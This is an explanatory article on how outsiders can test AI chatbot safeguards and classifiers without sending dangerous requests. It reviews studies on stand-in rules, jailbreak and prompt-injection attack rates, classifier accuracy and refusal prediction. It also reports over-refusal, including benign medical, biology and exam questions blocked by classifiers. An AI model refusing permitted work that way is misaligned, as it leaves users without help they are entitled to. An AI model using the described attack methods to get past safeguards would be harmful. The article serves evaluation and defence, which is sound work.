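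Two of the seven prompt templates in the Oversight Board's audit asked models to justify violence against an authority or write a limerick endorsing it, and the models refused more than 90% of those requests. A tester repeating the audit should leave out these templates because they add little to a test of political criticism and could lead a provider to flag the account for violence.

The larger danger is to testers who live under these laws. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). In July 2025, prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation after users prompted Grok to produce vulgar insults about Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Bianet describes an investigation into Grok, not its users, but a tester in Turkey who asks for a satirical poem about the president can't assume that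 prosecutors will always make that distinction.

A chatbot provider in China may have to report a tester to the authorities. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities, it must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. These rules could cover a list of prompts about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square that an American researcher could send without worry.

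Russia has gone further and, since September 2025, has fined people who deliberately search the internet for "extremist" material. International IDEA's *New law penalizes ‘extremist’ internet searches* (2025) describes this category as broad enough to include opposition parties' social media posts and literature about same-sex relationships. A court in the Sverdlovsk region fined the first person convicted, a 20-year-old man, less than $40, according to The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling ‘Extremist’ Content* (2025). A question to a chatbot may or may not count as a search under the law, but many chatbots now search the web to answer questions.

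A research group can reduce this risk by having members in a country with strong protection for speech send the prompts, as the Oversight Board did. Colleagues in the restrictive country should not send them, and the group should think carefully before naming those colleagues on the protocol or the account. Results from abroad may differ from what local users get, because a provider may apply different restrictions to them. The Board also wrote all its prompts in English, so its results may not hold for someone who asks in Thai or Turkish.

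## Harmless rules that stand in for dangerous topics

A model can state a rule and still break it. Testing whether it does this on a dangerous topic requires dangerous requests, so a tester can substitute a harmless rule, such as never writing a certain word, and try to make the model break that instead. If the model fails the test, it produces a forbidden word rather than dangerous content.

The method relies on a distinction that Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) draw in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. Every safeguard needs a definition of what to forbid and a way to enforce it. When a chatbot gives dangerous help, the definition may have left out that request, or the model may have answered despite the definition. It is often hard to tell which, because specialists disagree about what should be forbidden. If a harmless stand-in rule bans a particular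 word instead, nobody can dispute whether an answer contains it, so every failure is a failure of enforcement.

### A rule against one word

Kim and colleagues used the rule that a model must never output the word "purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 of them for the final test. Before any training, three small open models avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then tried several ways of enforcing the rule. The table gives the share of answers that followed it.

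| Method of enforcement | Ordinary questions | Questions with text chosen to defeat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to avoid the word | 90.9–100% | at most 3.5% |
| Further training on examples of such text | 99.3–100% | 0–8.7% |
| Screening or altering the input | 100% | 0–37.5% |
| Searching the answer for the word | 100% | 100% |

The further training worked perfectly against text similar to the examples, but it failed once the researchers chose new text to suit the retrained models. Only output filtering kept working, because a program that withholds any answer containing "purple" applies the definition directly, however the question is worded.

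The attackers in this experiment had full access to the models' internals, which most outsiders lack. The models are also small and old. The low figures in the right-hand column are therefore a poor guide to how often a current commercial chatbot would fail.

The filter's perfect score doesn't carry over to real dangers either, because they have no exact definition that a program could search for. Kim and colleagues tested an inexact definition by taking a classifier that another test set uses to recognise harmful answers and using it to filter a model's answers on an ordinary reading-comprehension test. The filter enforced its definition perfectly, but the definition was bad, so it rejected 64.3% of the answers.

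Avoiding a word is also easier than withholding information. When the researchers asked one trained model what red and blue make, it described a colour between the two. That answer avoids the forbidden word but still tells the user most of what they wanted to know. A chatbot that explained how to make a poison without naming it would be no safer than one that named it.

### Harmless rules with newer models

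OpenAI now uses stand-in rules in training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of them based on the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority that OpenAI's models should follow when instructions conflict: the system prompt, the developer, the user, then tool outputs such as web pages. In each task, a higher-priority message sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-priority message tries to get the model to break it. A short program checks the answer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that the rules are simple so that a model can't fail merely because a rule is complicated, and that a program does the checking to avoid the errors of a judge model.

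Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the rules. Those who broke a given kind of rule on a given system shared a bounty, usually $510. The testers broke the rule in 36.2% of 271 tasks with GPT-5 mini, 11.7% of 265 tasks after the model had trained on the collection, and 7.1% of 268 tasks when a monitor also checked each of the trained model's answers. The monitor probably let some violations through because it was a second use of the same model, whereas the "purple" filter was an exact text search and could not miss any. The tasks covered only 19 kinds of rule, and many people attacked each, so the share of rules that at least one person broke was probably higher than these rates.

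The collection also includes requests that look forbidden but are allowed, such as asking for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential. A model trained without them scored slightly higher on safety than one trained on the full collection (0.974 against 0.957), but much lower on helpfulness (0.613 against 0.773). Any test with a stand-in rule also needs such requests, because without them a model could pass by refusing everything.

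Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that following harmless rules is related to real safety. They trained a model on harmless rules, then tested it on difficult, safety-sensitive conversations with a written safety policy in the system prompt. The training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. Many of the practice rules had also been in the system prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about refusals that a model learns directly and applies without a written policy.

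In a joint exercise with Anthropic, however, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and its own model o3 all scored 1.000, the maximum, on keeping a password secret, but the Claude models did worse than o3 on tests of how well their built-in safeguards resist deliberate attack. Grading errors explain part of that gap, since in one scenario the models scored about the same once OpenAI corrected for them. Even so, a stand-in test on which every model scores 100% can't show which has the stronger safeguards.

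Results may not even carry over from one kind of instruction conflict to another. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker got GPT-5.6 Sol to override higher-priority instructions in about 0.05% of direct attempts, but in 3.77% of attempts where the malicious instructions came through emails, web pages or other material from tools. Some of those tests may have involved real safety rules as well as harmless ones.

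A stand-in can also cover a whole subject. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made models treat school mathematics or biology as forbidden. When instructed in the system prompt to refuse maths questions, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of them, but the larger 405B version refused only 78.3%. Maths questions have known answers, so if a model breaks the rule, the tester can check whether its answer is correct without an expert.

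### Assistants with only one job

Many companies give a chatbot a single job, such as booking medical appointments, and tell it to decline everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, set up 21 assistants of this kind, each with a system prompt listing what it should and should not answer. They sent each assistant 50 on-topic questions, 3,351 off-topic ones from a general-knowledge exam, and a version of each off-topic question reworded to look on-topic. They tested 20 open models and six commercial ones. The table shows the English results for eight of these models.

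| Model | On-topic answered | Off-topic declined | Disguised off-topic declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
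| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the on-topic rate and the average of the two off-topic rates. It stays low if either part is low, so an assistant can't score well by declining everything. GPT-5 has an on-topic rate of 99.05 and an off-topic average of 80.9, so its score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.9 ÷ (99.05 + 80.9), or about 89. Readers should be careful with the paper's averages, because the introduction reports that models answered 12% of undisguised off-topic questions, but the 12 open models in the main results table answered about 30% on average.

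Lei and colleagues make the much larger claim that an assistant has "fundamentally lost control" if it answers a forbidden but harmless question. They treat such an answer as a sign that the model's safety guardrails are off, but they didn't test whether the same models also answer dangerous requests.

One of their experiments offers some support. They got several models to answer a disguised off-topic question and then continued the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, declined 99.6% of undisguised off-topic questions before this lapse and 53.0% after it, so one failure can lead to more. But the later questions were harmless too, and Gemma 3 27B declined slightly more of the undisguised questions after its lapse than before.

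Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good counterexample to Lei and colleagues' view. It declined only 7.9% of undisguised off-topic questions, so by their account its guardrails should have been almost entirely off. But Nikolić and colleagues had tested the same model on lookalike prompts, in this case school maths problems reworded to mention things like bombs, and it refused 92.8% of the problems. That figure is inflated because the researchers tried up to five alarming topics per problem until the model refused. The problems were also harmless, so the refusals were mistakes. Still, a model whose guardrails were off would not have refused so many. It seems likelier that Haiku was trained much more strongly to avoid alarming subjects than to stay on topic.

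Small changes to the set-up also changed the scores a lot. Adding a one-sentence reminder after each question to focus on the system prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's overall score from 53.9 to 95.0. The same reminder lowered Gemma 3 27B's score from 63.9 to 51.2, because Gemma began declining most on-topic questions. Turning on step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen-3 32B's refusals of undisguised off-topic questions from 96.5% to 37.9%, but raised those of the similar-sized Qwen-3 30B from 81.9% to 99.5%. A model's off-topic score therefore applies only to the prompt and reasoning mode used in the test. This is fine for a company that runs such an assistant, because it can test its own prompt, and the harmless rule is the one it wants the assistant to follow.

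### Exam questions about hazardous subjects

A different kind of stand-in keeps the hazardous subject but uses questions that are safe to publish. The best known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures what a model knows with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses it this way and reports a score of 71% on the chemistry questions.

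Anyone can send the same questions without asking for anything dangerous, but they can't show how well a model's refusals work because they almost never trigger one. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the set. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found almost the same with other models. gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones, and the rest refused none.

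The obvious explanation for the few refusals is that the questions are harmless, but the multiple-choice format also matters. When Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from WMDP in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Llama 3.1 8B refused a substantial share of the questions, though it had refused almost none in their original form. With options present, the model settles on a letter abruptly partway through its processing, and the gradual build-up that normally leads to a refusal never starts. Disabling the parts of the model that pick the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling randomly chosen parts had little effect. The causal evidence comes from this one small model, and the effect was weaker in the other model tested, Qwen3-8B.

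The finding may also apply to *OffTopicEval*, whose off-topic questions came from a multiple-choice exam. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the worst models at declining them, possibly in part because of the format.

A separate classifier can still react to the subject of a multiple-choice question, even if the model itself habitually picks an answer. This may be why exam questions have recently begun to set off refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of any text set. Basic science made up 92.3% of the refused MedQA questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones, so the refusals followed the subject closely. *Benchmark for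 Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined to say whether certain hazardous chemicals have a smell, though Opus 4.5 had answered.

All of these are false refusals. They show that a safeguard is active and blocks ordinary questions about medicine or chemistry, but a classifier that blocks a question about antibodies could still let a dangerous request through.

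Riskier tasks do draw refusals that may be correct. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of practical biology skills, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at a task with a harmful aim. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 ever refused. Making the tasks in a hazard test more dangerous can therefore trigger the safeguard, but the tester then has to send dangerous requests.

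### From the harmless rule to the dangerous one

The argument that a broken stand-in rule reveals a weak safeguard has three premises:

1. The system broke a harmless rule that was clear and easy to follow.
2. The system relies on the same means of enforcement for its rules on dangerous topics.
3. The rules on dangerous topics are at least as hard to keep.

If all three premises hold, the system will probably break its rules on dangerous topics too. A tester can establish the first directly by checking that the model follows the rule when nobody tries to make it do otherwise. The third is usually true because dangerous help has no exact definition and can take many forms.

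The second premise is the doubtful one. Providers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers for the worst subjects, while a stand-in rule usually depends on a sentence in the system prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much the two can differ. But the premise is close to true for some products, which protect their users mainly with written instructions. If a company's only safeguard against bad medical advice is a line in the system prompt, and its chatbot ignores a similar line about a banned word, the company should assume the medical rule is weak too. For a provider's own safeguards, the same failure is a warning and a reason to run a more direct test.

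Success is much weaker evidence than failure, because a rule against saying "purple" is easier to keep than a rule against helping with a dangerous topic. A chatbot that always avoids "purple" may still fail to recognise a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording. The stand-in doesn't test for this, because it was designed to avoid the problem of defining what is forbidden. It also doesn't test the provider's classifiers, since a classifier built to detect weapons research wouldn't be expected to react to the name of a colour.

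Harmless rules also don't remove all risk to the tester's account. A provider's monitoring may flag text written to defeat a ban on one word because it resembles text written to defeat a real safeguard. Anyone who goes beyond ordinary questions should therefore get permission for adversarial testing first.

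## Testing a safety classifier separately from the chatbot

A tester can give a safety classifier a piece of text and get a verdict without any chatbot writing an answer. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the tester learns about the failure without receiving harmful instructions. Testers can't find this kind of failure by using harmless stand-in rules.

Outsiders generally can't query the classifiers that protect the big chatbots. They can instead download a classifier, use a provider's moderation service or call a cloud company's guardrail. In practice, these options differ mainly in who receives the text.

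### Three ways to get a verdict

A downloaded classifier runs on the tester's own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one, available in two sizes, that takes a written policy and the text to judge, then returns a decision with its reasoning. Older classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. Because gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input, a tester can first try the set-up on a harmless rule, such as OpenAI's example of flagging gaming-forum posts about cheating. Ready-made policies also exist, including a set for teenagers' safety in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Other downloadable classifiers include Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

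With a downloaded classifier, no provider sees the text, so it can't count against an account. Some rules still apply, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists a usage policy alongside the open-source licence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the detailed policies the company uses for its own products, so a tester has to write or borrow a policy for the classifier to apply. A miss may then be caused by that policy rather than the model.

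The larger model needs expensive hardware, and a tester who rents that hardware may be sending the text to the hosting company. One possible host is Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but gpt-oss-safeguard is exempt from that rule, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

OpenAI's moderation service is free and needs no special hardware. It accepts text and images, and returns an overall flag plus a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. No category is specific to biological weapons or computer break-ins. The nearest is "illicit", which OpenAI defines as advice on committing illegal acts, such as shoplifting. Accuracy varies by category. On a measure where 1 means every violation scores above all other text, OpenAI reports 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for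 threatening harassment. Calling the service on its own is better for testing, because OpenAI also offers moderation scores as an add-on to ordinary chatbot requests, and the chatbot then still writes an answer.

OpenAI receives everything sent to this service. Its documentation lists no abuse-monitoring retention for moderation requests, compared with 30 days for ordinary chatbot requests. But OpenAI also writes on the same page that it creates abuse-monitoring logs for all API features by default. It doesn't explain whether a flagged moderation request can count against the account. Companies use the service to screen their users' messages, so OpenAI seems unlikely to punish them for submitting bad ones, but a tester should still ask for confirmation in writing. OpenAI clearly forbids sending known child sexual abuse material to the service.

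A guardrail is a set of filters that a company configures for its own product. On Bedrock, the company can use the ApplyGuardrail call to check text against its guardrail without running a chatbot. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains that the tester marks the text as a user's input or a model's output. The response shows whether the guardrail intervened and which filter was responsible. The standard filters cover insults, hate, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model, and the company can add its own forbidden topics. It can test some of these rules without any dangerous text. In one of AWS's examples, a guardrail with a rule against investment advice blocks a question about saving for retirement.

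AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (June 2026) introduced a newer API call that returns numeric scores and leaves the decision to the company. A tester can use the scores to see how close a safe prompt came to the blocking threshold.

AWS processes the text in both kinds of call. On its abuse detection page, AWS describes what it keeps for particular models and warns that it may suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions. The page doesn't cover calls that use only a guardrail, so it's unclear how those calls affect a customer's account.

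Results from both online services can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* warns that the models behind its filters update automatically. A downloaded classifier changes only when the tester replaces it, so tests of it are easier to repeat.

### An independent comparison

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared 11 systems in early 2025. Five were specialised products for detecting misuse. The other six were general-purpose language models simply told to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one.

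Their test set, BELLS, has 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts cover 11 subjects, with 30 on each. The researchers also made more than 5,000 disguised versions, for example by encoding the text or putting the request in a story. The table shows seven of the systems.

| System | Type | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | BELLS score |
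|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

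The two detection columns in the paper's table appear to be swapped. The figures listed for disguised prompts closely match the averages in a separate breakdown of plain prompts by subject, so the table above swaps the columns back.

The BELLS score gives half its weight to detecting harmful prompts, split equally between plain and disguised ones, and half to not flagging benign prompts. If the two detection rates are averaged, Youden's J equals 2 × score − 1, which gives 0.852 for GPT-4 and 0.400 for LLM Guard. LLM Guard gets a respectable score even though it flagged almost none of the plain harmful prompts. On those prompts alone, its J is 0.002, which means it flagged them at almost the same rate as benign ones.

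LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mainly look for attempts to trick a model, so their failure on plain requests is less surprising than it seems. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to handle both. Testers need to know what a classifier is meant to detect before they choose prompts for it.

The researchers conclude that general ability matters more than specialised design. The results fit that view, but two details weaken the comparison somewhat. NeMo, the best specialised product, was itself GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4, which came first, had helped label the test prompts, though people reviewed the borderline and harmful ones.

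The researchers tested Llama Guard 4 only on plain harmful prompts, and it flagged about 63% of them on average, fewer than any of the six general models. It flagged 46.7% of requests for expert advice, while none of the general models flagged more than 30%. It flagged 70% of the 30 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while each general model flagged all of them. By the rule of three, a model that flags all 30 could still miss up to about 10% of such prompts. The paper gives no false alarm rate for Llama Guard.

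All these systems are now old, and the comparison doesn't cover the classifiers inside Claude or ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't access. The test set may be more useful today than the rankings. The researchers keep it private to prevent misuse but accept requests for access, so another tester might not have to write new dangerous prompts.

### The nuclear classifier

An AI company may not know which requests about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the difficulty as distinguishing a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

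NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the test. With synthetic prompts, the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information, and Anthropic didn't have to reveal users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of prompts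 at more than 300.

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. All the errors were therefore missed concerning prompts, and a 5.2% miss rate produces a 3.8% overall error rate only if about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. With no false alarms in a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

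Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. But when Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a useful blind test, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an outsider with real expertise.

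### Why most flags can be false alarms

A false alarm rate of 4% would make a classifier nearly useless on ordinary traffic, and even a much lower rate is a problem when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table shows the results for 10 million requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
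|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Safe** | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier raises about 10,095 flags, of which 95 are right, or about 1 in 106. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The same classifier would look almost perfect in a typical test. With 1,000 dangerous prompts and 1,000 safe ones, it would raise about 951 flags, and 950 of them, or 99.9%, would be right. Readers need to know how common dangerous prompts were in the test to interpret that percentage.

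A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier examines only the 10,095 flagged requests, catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the safe ones. About 90 dangerous requests and 100 safe ones remain, so nearly half of the final flags are right. However, the system now misses about 10 dangerous requests instead of 5. Real classifiers may also make the same mistakes, in which case the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

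Small test sets can't establish rates this low. To show that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 safe prompts with no false alarms, and BELLS has 330 benign prompts. A larger test is practical with a downloaded classifier, because the tester can run thousands of safe prompts through it without affecting an account. The tester still has to find prompts that resemble what people really ask, which is much easier for providers because they have real user traffic.

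### False alarms on real traffic

The simplest measurement is how often a classifier blocks live requests. Hardly any requests are dangerous, so the share it blocks is close to its false alarm rate. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first generation of these classifiers had raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. With a false alarm rate of 0.05% and the other assumptions of the example above, about 1 flag in 54 would be right.

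Newer models have stricter classifiers, and Anthropic's figures for them are harder to compare. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. This figure counts sessions instead of single requests, and it doesn't separate justified switches from mistaken ones.

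Averages also hide how much block rates vary between types of questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. In a small test the same month, an individual tester, seconds0, found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. Most users rarely ask such questions, so these blocks barely affect the overall average.

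Anthropic had expected this. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use it for other things. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model.

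A provider can also sample real conversations and have a language model label them. For its September 2026 models, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Claude models and had an AI grader pick out the sessions that involved only defensive work, such as fixing known weaknesses. It then measured how many of those sessions each model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers again blocked fewer than Fable 5's and more than Opus 5's. This method gives a false alarm rate for the people most likely to be wrongly blocked, which a count across all traffic can't do. However, it relies on the grader's labels, and users of the older models may have asked for different things than users of Fable 5.1.

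Providers and users may disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block even though the company knows they are likely to be benign, and it calls these blocks false positives. The September system card instead defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which would exclude the safety margin. Under either definition, a nurse whose harmless question falls inside the margin still gets a false refusal.

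The margin is partly a defence against attackers. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. If a provider publishes only one of these two rates, readers can't see whether improving it made the other worse.

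### From one classifier to the whole chatbot

To measure a classifier's misses, someone still has to write or obtain dangerous text and store it securely. The problem is greater for classifiers that judge answers, because dangerous answers are usually more harmful than dangerous requests. A tester without specialist support should therefore test these classifiers only on safe answers, to measure false alarms.

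A public classifier may also differ greatly from the one that protects a chatbot. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard using the same approach as its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, but the two are different models. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic's newer system is even harder to imitate, because its first stage uses Claude's internal activity and can't work on text alone.

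Even testing the exact classifier that a provider uses would only partly show how its chatbot handles harmful requests. In the BELLS study, general models often answered requests that they had labelled as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. Correct labels therefore prevent harm only if the system acts on them. Conversely, OpenAI warns that its moderation model may flag a chatbot's refusal for discussing something harmful, so a flagged answer isn't always a failure to refuse.

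A tester can measure how often the whole system fails only by testing the classifier and the model on the same requests, because their separate failure rates don't determine the combined rate. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests, the model on its own answers 10% of them, and the system blocks everything the classifier flags. A dangerous request then gets an answer only if both layers fail. That would happen for 0.5% of dangerous requests if the failures were independent, 5% if the model answered every request the classifier missed, and none if the two never failed on the same request.

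## Whether missed dangerous requests can be counted without sending any

A chatbot's miss rate depends on its classifiers and its model working together, and every measurement of it so far has used dangerous requests. A short argument concludes that this is unavoidable:

1. The miss rate is a fact about dangerous requests, namely the share of them that the system answers.
2. A tester can estimate it only by observing how the system handles such requests, or by observing something known to track how it handles them.
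3. Nobody has a substitute that is known to track it closely enough.

It follows that someone must send some dangerous requests.

The first premise is true by definition and the second is hard to deny. The third could become false if researchers found a good enough substitute, but the evidence so far supports it. For example, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Super responded similarly to the main protein-design prompts but very differently to the positive controls.

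Even if someone has to send dangerous requests to count the ones a system misses, that is no reason for an ordinary user to try, because the provider's own staff could run them on a private copy of the system.

### Stopping after the first words

Refusals often begin with recognisable words, so a tester could cut the answer off after a few tokens and see whether the chatbot was refusing without receiving the harmful part. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a version that needs no written answer. It adds up the probabilities that the model assigns, before writing its first token, to a list of refusal openings such as "I cannot".

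This makes the test safer, but the tester still has to send the dangerous request, so the conclusion stands.

A reply's first words can also mislead. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that about 88% of a small Llama model's refusals opened with "I can't". But the model gave those words a higher probability on a refused prompt than on an answered one only about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some models also open with a refusal phrase and then help, as GPT-5 mini often did in Jordan's test.

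Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are harder still to test. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that they tend to start with words like "Okay" whether or not the final answer is harmful. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), some prompts could lead to either a refusal or an answer, depending on the reasoning the model happened to write. So when a tester stops such a model after its first words, it may not yet be settled whether the model will refuse.

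### Predicting refusals from internal states

Testers can examine the internal activity of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for signs of whether it will refuse a request before it writes anything. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried this on 15 open-weight models with 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. Their method compares a model's internal activity with its average activity on harmful requests it refused and its average activity on harmless requests it answered, usually 100 of each.

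This comparison, made just before the reply began, ranked a refused harmful prompt above an answered harmful one 90% of the time for the median model. The range across models was 67% to 97%. For harmless prompts, the median was 89%. When the comparison was made slightly earlier, at the last word of the request, the medians were much lower, at 71% for harmful prompts and 62% for harmless ones.

Mishra and colleagues wanted an independent check on harmful requests, and were disappointed that the better reading mostly copied the model's own decision, including its mistakes. Someone who only wants to predict refusals needs such a copy. A weakness of their test is that it identified refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial, sanitised or differently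 worded refusals.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports over 95% accuracy for a simple predictor of refusals. However, the refused examples came from a set of harmful requests and the answered ones from ordinary chats, so the predictor could have scored well just by recognising harmful subjects. Both the BELLS study and *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabaszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can recognise a prompt as unsafe and still answer it.

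Yin and colleagues also found that in several poorly protected reasoning models, the refusal signal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply only at the last few tokens before the answer. A reading taken before the drop would have wrongly predicted refusals, making the models seem safer than they were.

Even a perfect predictor has to process the dangerous request. So does a model asked to predict its own refusals; Gondil had to show the models each request in full. Running a downloaded model on a private computer keeps the request away from providers, and the model needn't write an answer. But outsiders can't read the internal states of Claude or ChatGPT, and those states wouldn't reveal what a separate classifier would do.

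### Dangerous requests that providers already have

Providers could study the dangerous requests that people already send them in earnest, instead of writing new ones. OpenAI already does something similar. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve the models, and removed identifying details. They deleted the last answer from each conversation and had a newer model write a replacement. A grader counted bad answers in 20 categories, some for forbidden content and others for dishonest behaviour. The researchers used these counts to forecast how each new model would behave, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour in real use after release.

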